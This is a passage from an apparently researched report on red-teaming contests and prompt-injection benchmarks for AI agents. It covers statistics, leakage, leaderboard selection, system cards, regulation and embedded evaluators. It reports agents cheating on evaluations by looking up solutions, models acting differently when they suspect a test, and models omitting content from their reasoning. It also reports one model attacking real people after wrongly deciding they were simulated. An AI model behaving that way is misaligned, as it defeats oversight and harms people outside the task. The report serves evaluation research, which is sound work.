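| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | 299,572 |

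A clean result does little to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 prompts, because the second will almost always pass too.

Kaur expresses this as a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. One is that the model fails at rate *p* and the other that it fails half as often. For a clean result on *n* prompts, the ratio is

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

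With 520 prompts and a rate of 1 per cent, this ratio is 0.073, so someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses should now give the worse one a probability of about 7 per cent. With a rate of 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the worse hypothesis falls only from 50 to 44 per cent.

The derivation is correct, but the numbers depend on which two hypotheses an evaluator compares. Distinguishing a failure rate from half that rate is demanding. If the alternative is a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio at 0.1 per cent is 0.59 instead of 0.77, so the clean result provides about twice as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. Kaur's conclusion that no feasible benchmark can certify the rarest harms also depends on her assumed ceiling of 100,000 independent trials. That ceiling puts the limit at about one failure in 72,000 if a clean result has to halve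 the odds of the worse hypothesis.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, Kaur's rule requires a clean result to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts when the rate in question is 1 per cent and about 92,000 when it is 0.01 per cent.

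She also says that when failures are fairly common, a clean result outweighs a single observed failure. In 520 prompts, a model with a failure rate of 1 per cent should fail about five times, and one with half that rate two or three times. Even a single failure is therefore evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than no failures. When the comparison is between a rate of 0.1 per cent and half that, a single failure is evidence for the higher rate.

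### What the calculation assumes

Evaluators can easily overstate the number of independent trials. Kaur notes that benchmark developers often write many prompts from one template. If 299 prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 157 independent prompts. With the same approximate correction, a clean result would exclude failure rates above about 1.9 per cent, rather than 1 per cent.

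In Anthropic's report on its earlier model Claude 2, four of 328 test prompts led to an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The company collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than answers. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate per prompt was between 0.3 and 3.1 per cent. The result does not give the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

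The test prompts also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection with 9,089 real conversations and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This is unsurprising, since most people don't attack chatbots. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but no large public collection of those exists. Without some reason to think the test prompts resemble real prompts, a clean result puts no limit on how often the model will fail in use.

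If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each one on the reply to the one before, the messages are not independent, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different attacker, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over.

### Whether an attack separates safe from unsafe models

One campaign can still provide more evidence about a model's safety than thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptably safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because an unsafe model withstands the attack 10 per cent of the time and a safe one 90 per cent. If an unsafe model instead failed one fixed prompt in 1,000, and a safe one failed half as often, the model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts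 without a failure to shift the odds as much.

If the team would break the safe model 85 per cent of the time, and its success rate against unsafe models is still 90 per cent, a failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. A successful campaign barely helps to tell the two models apart, because it was likely either way. An attack success rate on its own cannot distinguish this team from the more useful one. Kaur writes that the evidence in these two cases differs by two orders of magnitude, but by her own figures, one campaign in the first case provides about five times as much evidence as one in the second, measured on a logarithmic scale.

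This quantifies the security researchers' view that a clean result depends on how hard people tried. To use it, an organiser needs to know how often the attackers would have broken an unsafe model. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to be capable of the harm. The organiser gives it to the same attackers under the same conditions and counts how often they succeed. If they can't break the control, their failure against the real target is little evidence that the target is safe. The organiser also needs to estimate how often they would break an acceptable model, which is harder because people must first agree on what is acceptable.

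The Arena had something close to a positive control, though an unplanned one. Attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios, including the 24 in which they failed to break Opus. Participants could therefore succeed in those 24 scenarios, so Opus's clean results there are evidence that it is more robust than Gemini. They are weaker evidence that Opus has no serious flaw, since people who can break a vulnerable model may miss a subtle fault in a strong one. A control with a planted, hard-to-find fault would test the attackers better. Even then, the result would be too optimistic if the target model recognised that it was being tested and behaved more carefully than the control.

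## Who holds the hidden material and who can check the result

Most people who read the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena have to take them on trust. To check them, they would need the attacks, the judges' verdicts and the models exactly as they were during the contest. If the organisers published all this, anyone could check the results, but labs could also train their next models on the attacks, and criminals could use them. A secret test stays useful for longer, but outsiders can't catch its mistakes. Sculley and colleagues accept that drawback in tests of what models can do. It is more serious in a safety contest, because some of the companies whose models are under attack also help fund the contest.

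### Leaks without a thief

The files that entrants are allowed to use may reveal the answers, even if the answers themselves are locked away. The contest on extraterrestrial signals had two such leaks, the timestamps and a difference in rounding. The organisers had added artificial signals to real recordings from a radio telescope and had carefully matched the averages and spreads of the two. But their code stored the artificial signals as 16-bit numbers, which keep about three significant digits, while the recordings used 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. The difference in rounding shifted the average and spread very slightly, enough to show which files contained a signal.

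Sculley and colleagues describe several similar accidents. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found and used an earlier research paper that included summary statistics and a graph of the test data. In another contest, the organisers shuffled two sets of data with the same random seed, so the order of one helped teams predict the order of the other. Medical images have included a hand-drawn circle around the suspicious patch of skin.

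None of these leaks involved a break-in. A private leaderboard won't necessarily expose such a leak, because the hidden files usually come from the same process as the public ones and carry the same traces. Kaggle counts on its thousands of entrants to notice and report leaks, but a safety contest with 20 teams has far fewer people looking. A safety contest may also depend on synthetic material, which Sculley and colleagues consider especially prone to such traces. For example, if an organiser trains clean models on one machine and trojaned models on another, the two sets could differ in ways unrelated to the trojans. In a contest on filters, if people write the attacks and a language model writes the harmless messages, a filter can score well by detecting whether a person or a model wrote each message.

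Agents can also look for the answers during the test. CAISI searched its old logs and found that some agents had looked up published solutions to security puzzles on the internet, in at least 0.3 per cent of the logs on one benchmark. CAISI also reports that others had found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. The effect can be much larger. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which found that models' scores fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked a site that hosted many benchmarks. CyberScoop reports that the UK AI Security Institute has since found some cheating by all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested.

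In a contest between attack programs, an entry with internet access could fetch a known attack instead of finding a new one. CAISI discovered its own cases only because it had kept logs collected for other purposes.

### The best of 27 private tests

A company that takes a test many times and publishes only its best score can mislead readers even if every score is accurate. This became a public dispute in April 2025 over LMArena, the site where people vote on models' answers. Meta had just released its Llama 4 models, and a version of one that Meta had customised to please voters had appeared on the site. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

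Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how much private testing had gone on. They collected random votes from the site between January and March and worked out which companies owned the anonymous models. Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release and Google had tested ten, while no academic lab had tested any. Companies could see how each variant performed, but the public leaderboard never showed the variants they chose not to release.

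The advantage from luck is easy to calculate. If *N* variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of *σ*, the highest score will on average be too high by about

- 1.5*σ* for 10 variants
- 2.0*σ* for 27 variants
- 2.25*σ* for 50 variants

How much this matters depends on *σ*. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report two inconsistent gains. A gain of about 100 points from ten variants implies a *σ* of about 65, while a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants implies a *σ* of about 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation's spread was arbitrary. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a *σ* of about 5, and adds that even this gain disappears as new votes come in after the release.

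LMArena's figure is close to what luck alone would produce if all 50 variants were equally good. Real variants also differ in quality, and new votes do not remove the advantage of picking a variant that voters truly prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But a company that tests 27 variants can outrank a company that entered only once, even if the second company's models are generally better. Voters' preferences may also differ from what other users need.

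Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the gap is noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a company allowed to choose which score to publish would still have gained four places. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

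A company that runs more private tests also collects more of the public's questions, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little gain on other tasks. LMArena points out that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

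Neither side is neutral. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed their model less often than others. They disclose this. Their main recommendation, that LMArena publish every score and let nobody withdraw one, would apply to Cohere too. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response didn't address the selection of the best score, and argued that hiding the other scores also deprives the public of useful information about the companies.

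LMArena changed its rules but did not adopt that recommendation. Under its 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score was provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. By April 2026 this applied to every model that had been tested anonymously, according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), published under the site's new name, Arena. Companies may still test several variants and keep the results private. In 2025 the site also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it, but under the 2026 policy it promises only a fraction of the data.

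The same selection could happen with attack rates. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs private arenas for labs, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Suppose a lab has ten safeguards that each let through 1 per cent of attacks, and it tests each with 2,000 independent attempts. On average, 20 attacks will succeed against each safeguard, but only about 13 will succeed against the luckiest one, so the lab could truthfully publish a rate of 0.65 per cent. Testing ten safeguards is probably wise, but readers need to know how many the lab tested and whether the published rate comes from attempts made after it had chosen one.

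### Who gets the attacks

After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan divided up the attack data according to who could use it for defence and who could misuse it. Dziemian and colleagues explain the rules:

- Each partner lab received all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download.
- The UK and US institutes received everything.
- The public received the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on no closed model.
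- Anyone may ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set of 2,679 selected attacks.

Each lab can train its next model on the attacks it received. The institutes can look for weaknesses that several labs' models share, which no single lab can see from its own portion of the data. CAISI plans to use the data when it advises on the design of later contests. No lab gets a collection of working attacks on its rivals' closed models.

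The 95 attacks in the public portion are safe to release because they are weak. All the closed models in the replay resisted them, so they are of little use for checking the published results. If a new closed model also resists them, that shows almost nothing about how it compares with the others.

Once a lab has trained on the old attacks, they are no longer a fair test of its models. Suppose 100 attacks break a model, and the lab trains the next model until it resists 95 of them. Someone then writes 100 new attacks that also break the old model, and 60 of them break the new one. The training has helped, but anyone testing with the old attacks would conclude that the lab had solved 95 per cent of the problem, when the true figure is closer to 40. A second lab that never received the old attacks could have a more robust model and still score worse on them.

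Testing each lab's models only on attacks that the lab did not receive would not ensure that the attacks were unseen. Dziemian and colleagues replayed nearly the whole set on every model, including those that run on their developers' servers. Under Kaggle's strict rule, those developers have therefore had a chance to see the attacks on their rivals' models too. In the replay, 16 per cent of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a large improvement on this set, but we can't tell from the replay how much of it would hold against new attacks.

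For this reason Gray Swan writes new scenarios for each round. But nobody can directly compare one round with the next, because the new scenarios may be harder or easier. Sculley and colleagues warn that benchmarks with changing questions risk "moving the goal posts". An organiser can reduce the problem by entering a few old models in each new round. Open-weight models suit this best, since no company can alter or withdraw the organiser's copy.

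### Sponsors, late entries and changing models

Anthropic proposed the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and commented on its design, and its models were the most robust. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the labs that helped design the scenarios, but not Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack rate. There is no sign that anyone deliberately biased the contest, and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier was among the easiest models to break in the replay even though Amazon had helped with the design. But a lab that helps write scenarios may think first of the dangers it has already trained its models to resist, without meaning to favour itself.

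The UK and US institutes are in the best position to check the results because they have the full data and don't sell models. But they are not complete outsiders, since both commented on the scoring and the scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the analysis methods. Labs again helped sponsor the 2025 agent contest, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a clearer separation of roles, in which the two governments' institutes coordinated the judging and their experts could review an automated verdict if a participant appealed.

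A sponsor may also own the hidden material. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see the solutions, except for those in a holdout set. In a statement in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch says that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch should have insisted on being open with the contributing mathematicians. Outsiders can't verify a verbal agreement. The holdout set is a better safeguard, because Epoch can compare OpenAI's scores on problems it has seen and problems it hasn't. Even Kaggle, which offers to look after other people's hidden tests, belongs to Google, whose own models may be among those tested.

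Labs can also affect a result by when they enter a model. A late start may have raised the attack rate for OpenAI's o3 in the 2025 contest, but it may also leave attackers too little time to work out how to break a model. In the Arena, successful attacks on several models began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably because attackers had found a strategy and begun to reuse it. GPT-5.1, which joined halfway through, was the only model that didn't receive that many attempts. An organiser who accepts a late model can at least compare it with the others over the same days.

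Some contest models are not available to outsiders. The 2025 contest had 22 models, including several that their developers had not yet released. The organisers later tested the collected attacks on 19 models, including every publicly available contest model and at least two new ones. At most 17 of the 19 were therefore from the contest, so at least five of the original models must have been unavailable to the public. Nobody outside could repeat the results for those models, even with all the attacks.

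A released model can also differ from the one in the contest, as with Llama 4. Arena now requires companies that give early access to a model to confirm in writing that the public version is identical, and removes the score if it differs. Results also depend on how a model is run. Of the replayed attacks, 35 per cent succeeded against Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning and 30 per cent with it. Dziemian and colleagues also asked labs to switch off the extra filters that some put around their models, so their rates describe models without a layer of protection that customers may have. In October 2026 Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on Gray Swan's public platform has its guardrails on. Before comparing the two years, a reader would need to know whether those guardrails include the filters that the earlier contest left out.

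### Attacks that fail the second time

An attack that succeeded once may fail when rerun on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had first broken, a sizeable share failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Chance explains much of this, since a model can answer the same text differently each time. The organisers ran each attack only once per model because there were so many, and they acknowledge that a single run can be unreliable. An attack that works half the time has a 50 per cent chance of failing one rerun, but only about a 3 per cent chance of failing five in a row.

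If the model runs on its developer's server, an attack may fail on a rerun by chance or because the developer has changed something. One rerun isn't enough to tell which. An organiser could find out by running some of the attacks 20 times each during the contest and again later. If an attack worked ten times out of 20 during the contest and works twice out of 20 a month later, the model or its settings have probably changed.

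Software can also cause differences, as it did in the 2023 trojan contest, where the organisers' server and entrants' own computers could produce different text even when the model always chose the most likely next word. Two programs may do the same arithmetic in a slightly different order and round it differently. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can decide which one the model chooses, and every later word may then change. An attack that worked perfectly on an entrant's computer could therefore fail on the server, and in the final phase the server returned only a score, without the text that would have shown why.

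Mazeika told entrants which version of the software the server used and said they could either run their own copy of the organisers' scoring application or set up a container, a package that reproduces the server's software on another machine. Either would let a team find the discrepancy before using one of its five submissions. The same information would help an outsider repeat the scoring afterwards.

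### Keeping a test secret and still letting people check it

Organisers have several ways to let others check a result without publishing the whole test at once.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A custodian keeps the test | The method and the published totals | The custodian's honesty and care |
| Entrants hand over software | The rules and their own scores | The hidden data and how the organiser ran the entries |
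| The organiser releases the test later | Past results, if the models still exist | The current result |
| The organiser tests models on request | The score of a model they choose | The quality of the attacks and the judge |
| The organiser publishes half the test | Results on the public half | Results on the private half |

Handing over software works well for detectors and filters, as it did with TrojAI's server. It works poorly for contests that attack a leading lab's model, because the lab is unlikely to hand the model over. Those contests have to send their attacks to the lab's servers instead.

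Delayed release gives outsiders the most material to check. LiveBench, a benchmark that Sculley and colleagues describe, adds new questions every week from recent articles and papers, publishing the older ones and holding back the newest. Unlike an old mathematics problem, an old attack might do harm once published. A lab can repair a model on its own servers before the organiser releases the attacks that broke it. But nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so an attack may stay dangerous for as long as people use those copies.

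Testing on request hides the attacks from the requester only if the requester doesn't control the server where the model runs. An academic could ask Gray Swan to test an open model and would see only the score. If a lab requests a test of its own closed model, the attacks arrive on the lab's servers. Requests also need a limit, as leaderboard submissions do, because repeated requests give feedback on the same test.

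Publishing half of the test, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark does, lets outsiders study real examples and also helps detect training on the test. If a model does much better on the public half than on the private half, its developer may have trained on the published material, deliberately or not. Detecting a small advantage requires a large test. With 200 independent attacks in each half and a success rate of about 10 per cent, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about six percentage points.

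## What labs and regulators do with contest results

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a long report on how it tested the model. Contest evidence tends to reach these cards indirectly. Gray Swan uses attacks from its public contests in its private benchmarks, then runs new models on those benchmarks. A developer can then quote its model's score, which measures how well the model resists attacks that people mostly wrote against older models.

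### Scores in system cards

Anthropic's system cards are the clearest examples of how labs use contest results. Anthropic was the only developer with Gray Swan among its outside testers when VentureBeat compared three developers' security disclosures in early 2026.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview used the benchmark built from the 2025 agent contest. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a single attempt succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against Mythos Preview, about 18 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6 and about 14 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.6. This gap is good evidence that Mythos Preview resists this collection of attacks far better than the two older models.

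The score also leaves the benchmark with little further use. An evaluator would need roughly 47,000 independent attempts on each model to distinguish one that gives way in 0.1 per cent of attempts from one that gives way half as often. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly reports that the company's latest models have "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, meaning that their scores have almost no room to improve.

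Developers then need new tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But on tests of coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, criticises the card for reporting such declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's claim is compatible with this criticism, because a model can set a record on one set of attacks and do worse than an earlier model on another. For a company that wants a coding agent, the coding result is more relevant than the record.

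These claims also differ in scope. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 "our most robust model to date" on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. That compares it only with Anthropic's own models, whereas the June claim covered every result seen up to then.

Anthropic discusses this benchmark under "agentic safety", separately from the tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. It says that outside evaluators contribute to its decisions on whether to launch a model, but it does not list the benchmark score among its main grounds for judging catastrophic risk. In the card, Anthropic also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though the value of that finding depends on how hard people looked for one.

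When a lab changes its benchmark from one system card to the next, progress is as hard to track as it is between contests that use new scenarios. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark.

A high percentage may be less reassuring than it looks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. If every hostile web page had the same independent 2.87 per cent chance of hijacking the agent, an agent that read 24 of them would probably be hijacked at least once. A single percentage can also fail to show how often persistent attackers succeed. VentureBeat cites a test by the security company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 per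 cent of the time at baseline and 78.5 per cent over longer conversations. OpenAI's card for that model had no equivalent figure.

OpenAI is also trying to rely less on human attackers. It considers existing red teaming too hard to scale, so it trained GPT-Red, a model that learned to attack other models through *self-play*, in which the two sides improve by competing. The purpose is to find and repair weaknesses before release. That doesn't require an unbiased attack rate, since a developer can repair a weakness without knowing how common it is.

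Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is organised mainly around particular dangers. It has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and another on resistance to jailbreaks. A general prompt-injection score is hard to place in this structure, because a hijacked agent might leak an email or help with a cyberattack.

### What public bodies take from contests

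CAISI uses contests mainly to improve its own tests, but it also thinks comparing models can help people choose one. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, more capable models were not always more robust, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack.

CAISI had already made one such comparison without a contest. It found that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than those built on leading US models. Hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. Contest data can supply newer attacks for such evaluations. CAISI does not propose an attack success rate below which a model counts as safe enough to use.

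Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, runs its own contests. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps in English and regional languages. Points for each of the seven challenges depended on how often participants solved it. Officials from several governments observed the contest, including staff of the French and South Korean AI safety institutes.

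In its first observations, IMDA describes kinds of weakness, and it has not ranked any models. Simple requests extracted data from poorly protected apps, and an app could refuse a request once and grant it another time. In one example, a participant working in English needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data from an app, while a single plain question in Khmer was enough. An English-only contest would have missed this weakness, however many attempts the organisers allowed.

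Chouldechova and colleagues would have little objection to this use of contests, since IMDA does not need a rate to tell companies to test their apps in every language their customers use.

### The October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan relaunched on 20 October with its largest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, for which four AI developers provided $300,000 in prizes. The company has paid more than $1 million over its first 19 contests.

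Public contests give labs more than a score because they are also a way to recruit. Kahn reports that Gray Swan invites the best performers to join the group that works on its testing projects. About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's online community. Fredrikson told Kahn that the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep members interested.

The public platform offers only models with guardrails, whereas some private arenas use models without them, so the two kinds of contest measure different things. For example, if 100 attacks would each make the model misbehave without guardrails, and the guardrails stop 95 of them, the public contest records five successes. That is a fair estimate of what these attackers could do to a customer. The private contest records all 100, which is closer to what would happen if somebody found a way around the guardrails. A lab should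 want both numbers, but the public normally sees only the first because the private arenas are confidential.

The rules also require a person to operate each agent under test. Anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from that contest and later ones. Gray Swan builds simulated environments for the agents, attacks these environments itself, invites third parties to do the same, and watches for agents that break out. These precautions are sensible when the agents are good at finding software flaws, but they also make the contest less like ordinary use, in which an agent may work for hours with nobody watching.

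### What the rules require

None of the main rules for frontier developers obliges them to hold or enter a contest.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to mentioning a contest. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models should evaluate them rigorously, with red teaming as one possible method, and should use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The chapter's examples of how to monitor a model after release include bug bounties, community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards. A public red-teaming contest could reasonably count as one of these. But under the code, evaluators should also try about as hard as realistic attackers would, and a contest with a tight cap on attempts might not meet that standard.

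California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines these mainly as events like deaths, injuries and loss of control, so a successful attack on a simulated inbox would not normally qualify. Anthropic says in its September card that it has a single compliance framework for applicable rules, including this law and the EU code.

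Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

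Contests could still matter under these laws, because a developer that relies on a contest result in its published framework may have to defend that result to an auditor. The auditor could ask how many safeguards the developer tried in private before it published the best score, which a reader of the system card has no way to find out.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Some outside evaluators can now ask such questions without waiting for an audit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential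 information and ask them to delay publication.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, define an embedded evaluation as one in which independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its safety claims. A companion piece, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether its models try to subvert its control:

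1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the developer's own staff were using it.
4. The developer would detect reasoning aimed at it.

A contest can contribute directly only to the second claim. To check the first and third, somebody has to see the training process and the records of internal use. A contest could test a monitor, which is relevant to the fourth, but its entrants would not know whether the developer runs that monitor everywhere its agents work. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it does embedded evaluations itself, but the argument seems right, because no number of outside attempts will reveal what a company rewarded in training.

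Insiders miss different attacks than contestants do. Six people will not think of everything that several hundred strangers try, and labs probably would not have hired the Melbourne lawyer who did best on the original Arena. A contest also tests many companies' models against the same attackers in the same weeks, whereas an embedded evaluator works under a separate agreement with each company. Labs have less control over what an attacker finds in a public contest than over a report they may redact.

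The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. Insiders could check things that outsiders have to take on trust, such as whether the contest tested the model that customers use and whether the lab trained its next model on the attacks it received. They could also rerun the attacks on an unreleased model without sending the attacks to anyone else.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping scenarios secret stops a developer from training on them, but a model seeing a scenario for the first time can still notice that the company is invented and the inbox contains only 12 emails. If the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, even a completely secret test gives a misleading result.

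The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release, reports strong signs that models are aware of being evaluated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

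Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model acts on the belief that it is being tested, rather than only considering the possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method, which looks for signs in the model's internal activity that it treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 showed such signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

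Without such an estimate, an attack rate says surprisingly little about a model that usually recognises tests. Let *r* be the share of attempts in which the model treats the scenario as a test, *a* the success rate of those attempts and *b* the success rate of the rest. Then

measured rate = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

Only *b*, the attack success rate when a model does not treat an attempt as a test, describes real use. In a hypothetical contest, model A treats 90 per cent of attempts as tests. Attackers succeed in 0.5 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others, so its measured rate is 0.65 per cent. Model B behaves the same way whether or not it treats an attempt as a test, and attackers succeed 1 per cent of the time. Model A wins the contest, although in real use attackers would succeed against it twice as often as against model B.

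The uncertainty grows quickly as *r* approaches 100 per cent. If a model treated 96 per cent of attempts as tests and had a measured rate of 0.5 per cent, *b* could be as high as 12.5 per cent, because all the successes might have come from the remaining 4 per cent of attempts. There is no evidence that any model behaves so differently in the two cases, but the measured rate alone can't rule it out.

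An organiser could report separate rates for attempts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test and attempts in which it didn't. That helps only if the model writes down what it suspects. UK AISI also found that newer models can do more than older ones without writing out their reasoning. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model managed only six-minute problems. The newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) present these findings in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* and conclude that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models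 may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 suggests that a model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse as well as better. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

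A developer might dismiss a successful attack in a contest on the grounds that the model had identified the scenario as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their own case supports this, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can make the same mistake after release.

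### Which contest results this affects

Clean results and very low attack rates for the strongest models are the most likely to be misleading, because these models seem the most likely to recognise a test and a few extra failures in real use would change their rates the most. Rankings could also be wrong if models differ in how often they recognise a test or in how they respond when they do. Such differences probably can't account for the whole gap between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent in the Arena, but they might account for a gap between 0.5 and 1 per cent.

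In contests on indirect injection, an agent can suspect an attack without suspecting a test, so its caution is less likely to make the results misleading. An agent that notices a strange instruction in an email and ignores it should do the same in deployment, where it will receive similar emails. The results are misleading only if the agent's caution depends on signs of the contest, such as an obviously artificial office. Organisers can check for this by running the same attacks in a more realistic setting and seeing whether the success rate changes.

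Small, specialised detectors, such as a program that only estimates whether a video is fake, are unlikely to behave differently when a contest tests them, although they may still rely on accidental clues in the test data. Entries that use a capable language model may behave differently. If that model is the attacker and holds back because it suspects a test, the defence will look stronger than it is.

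## A contest designed step by step

Suppose a company is choosing between two models for an agent that will read its staff's email, and needs to know which one better resists indirect prompt injection. The hypothetical contest below shows how an organiser might find out. Its results are invented.

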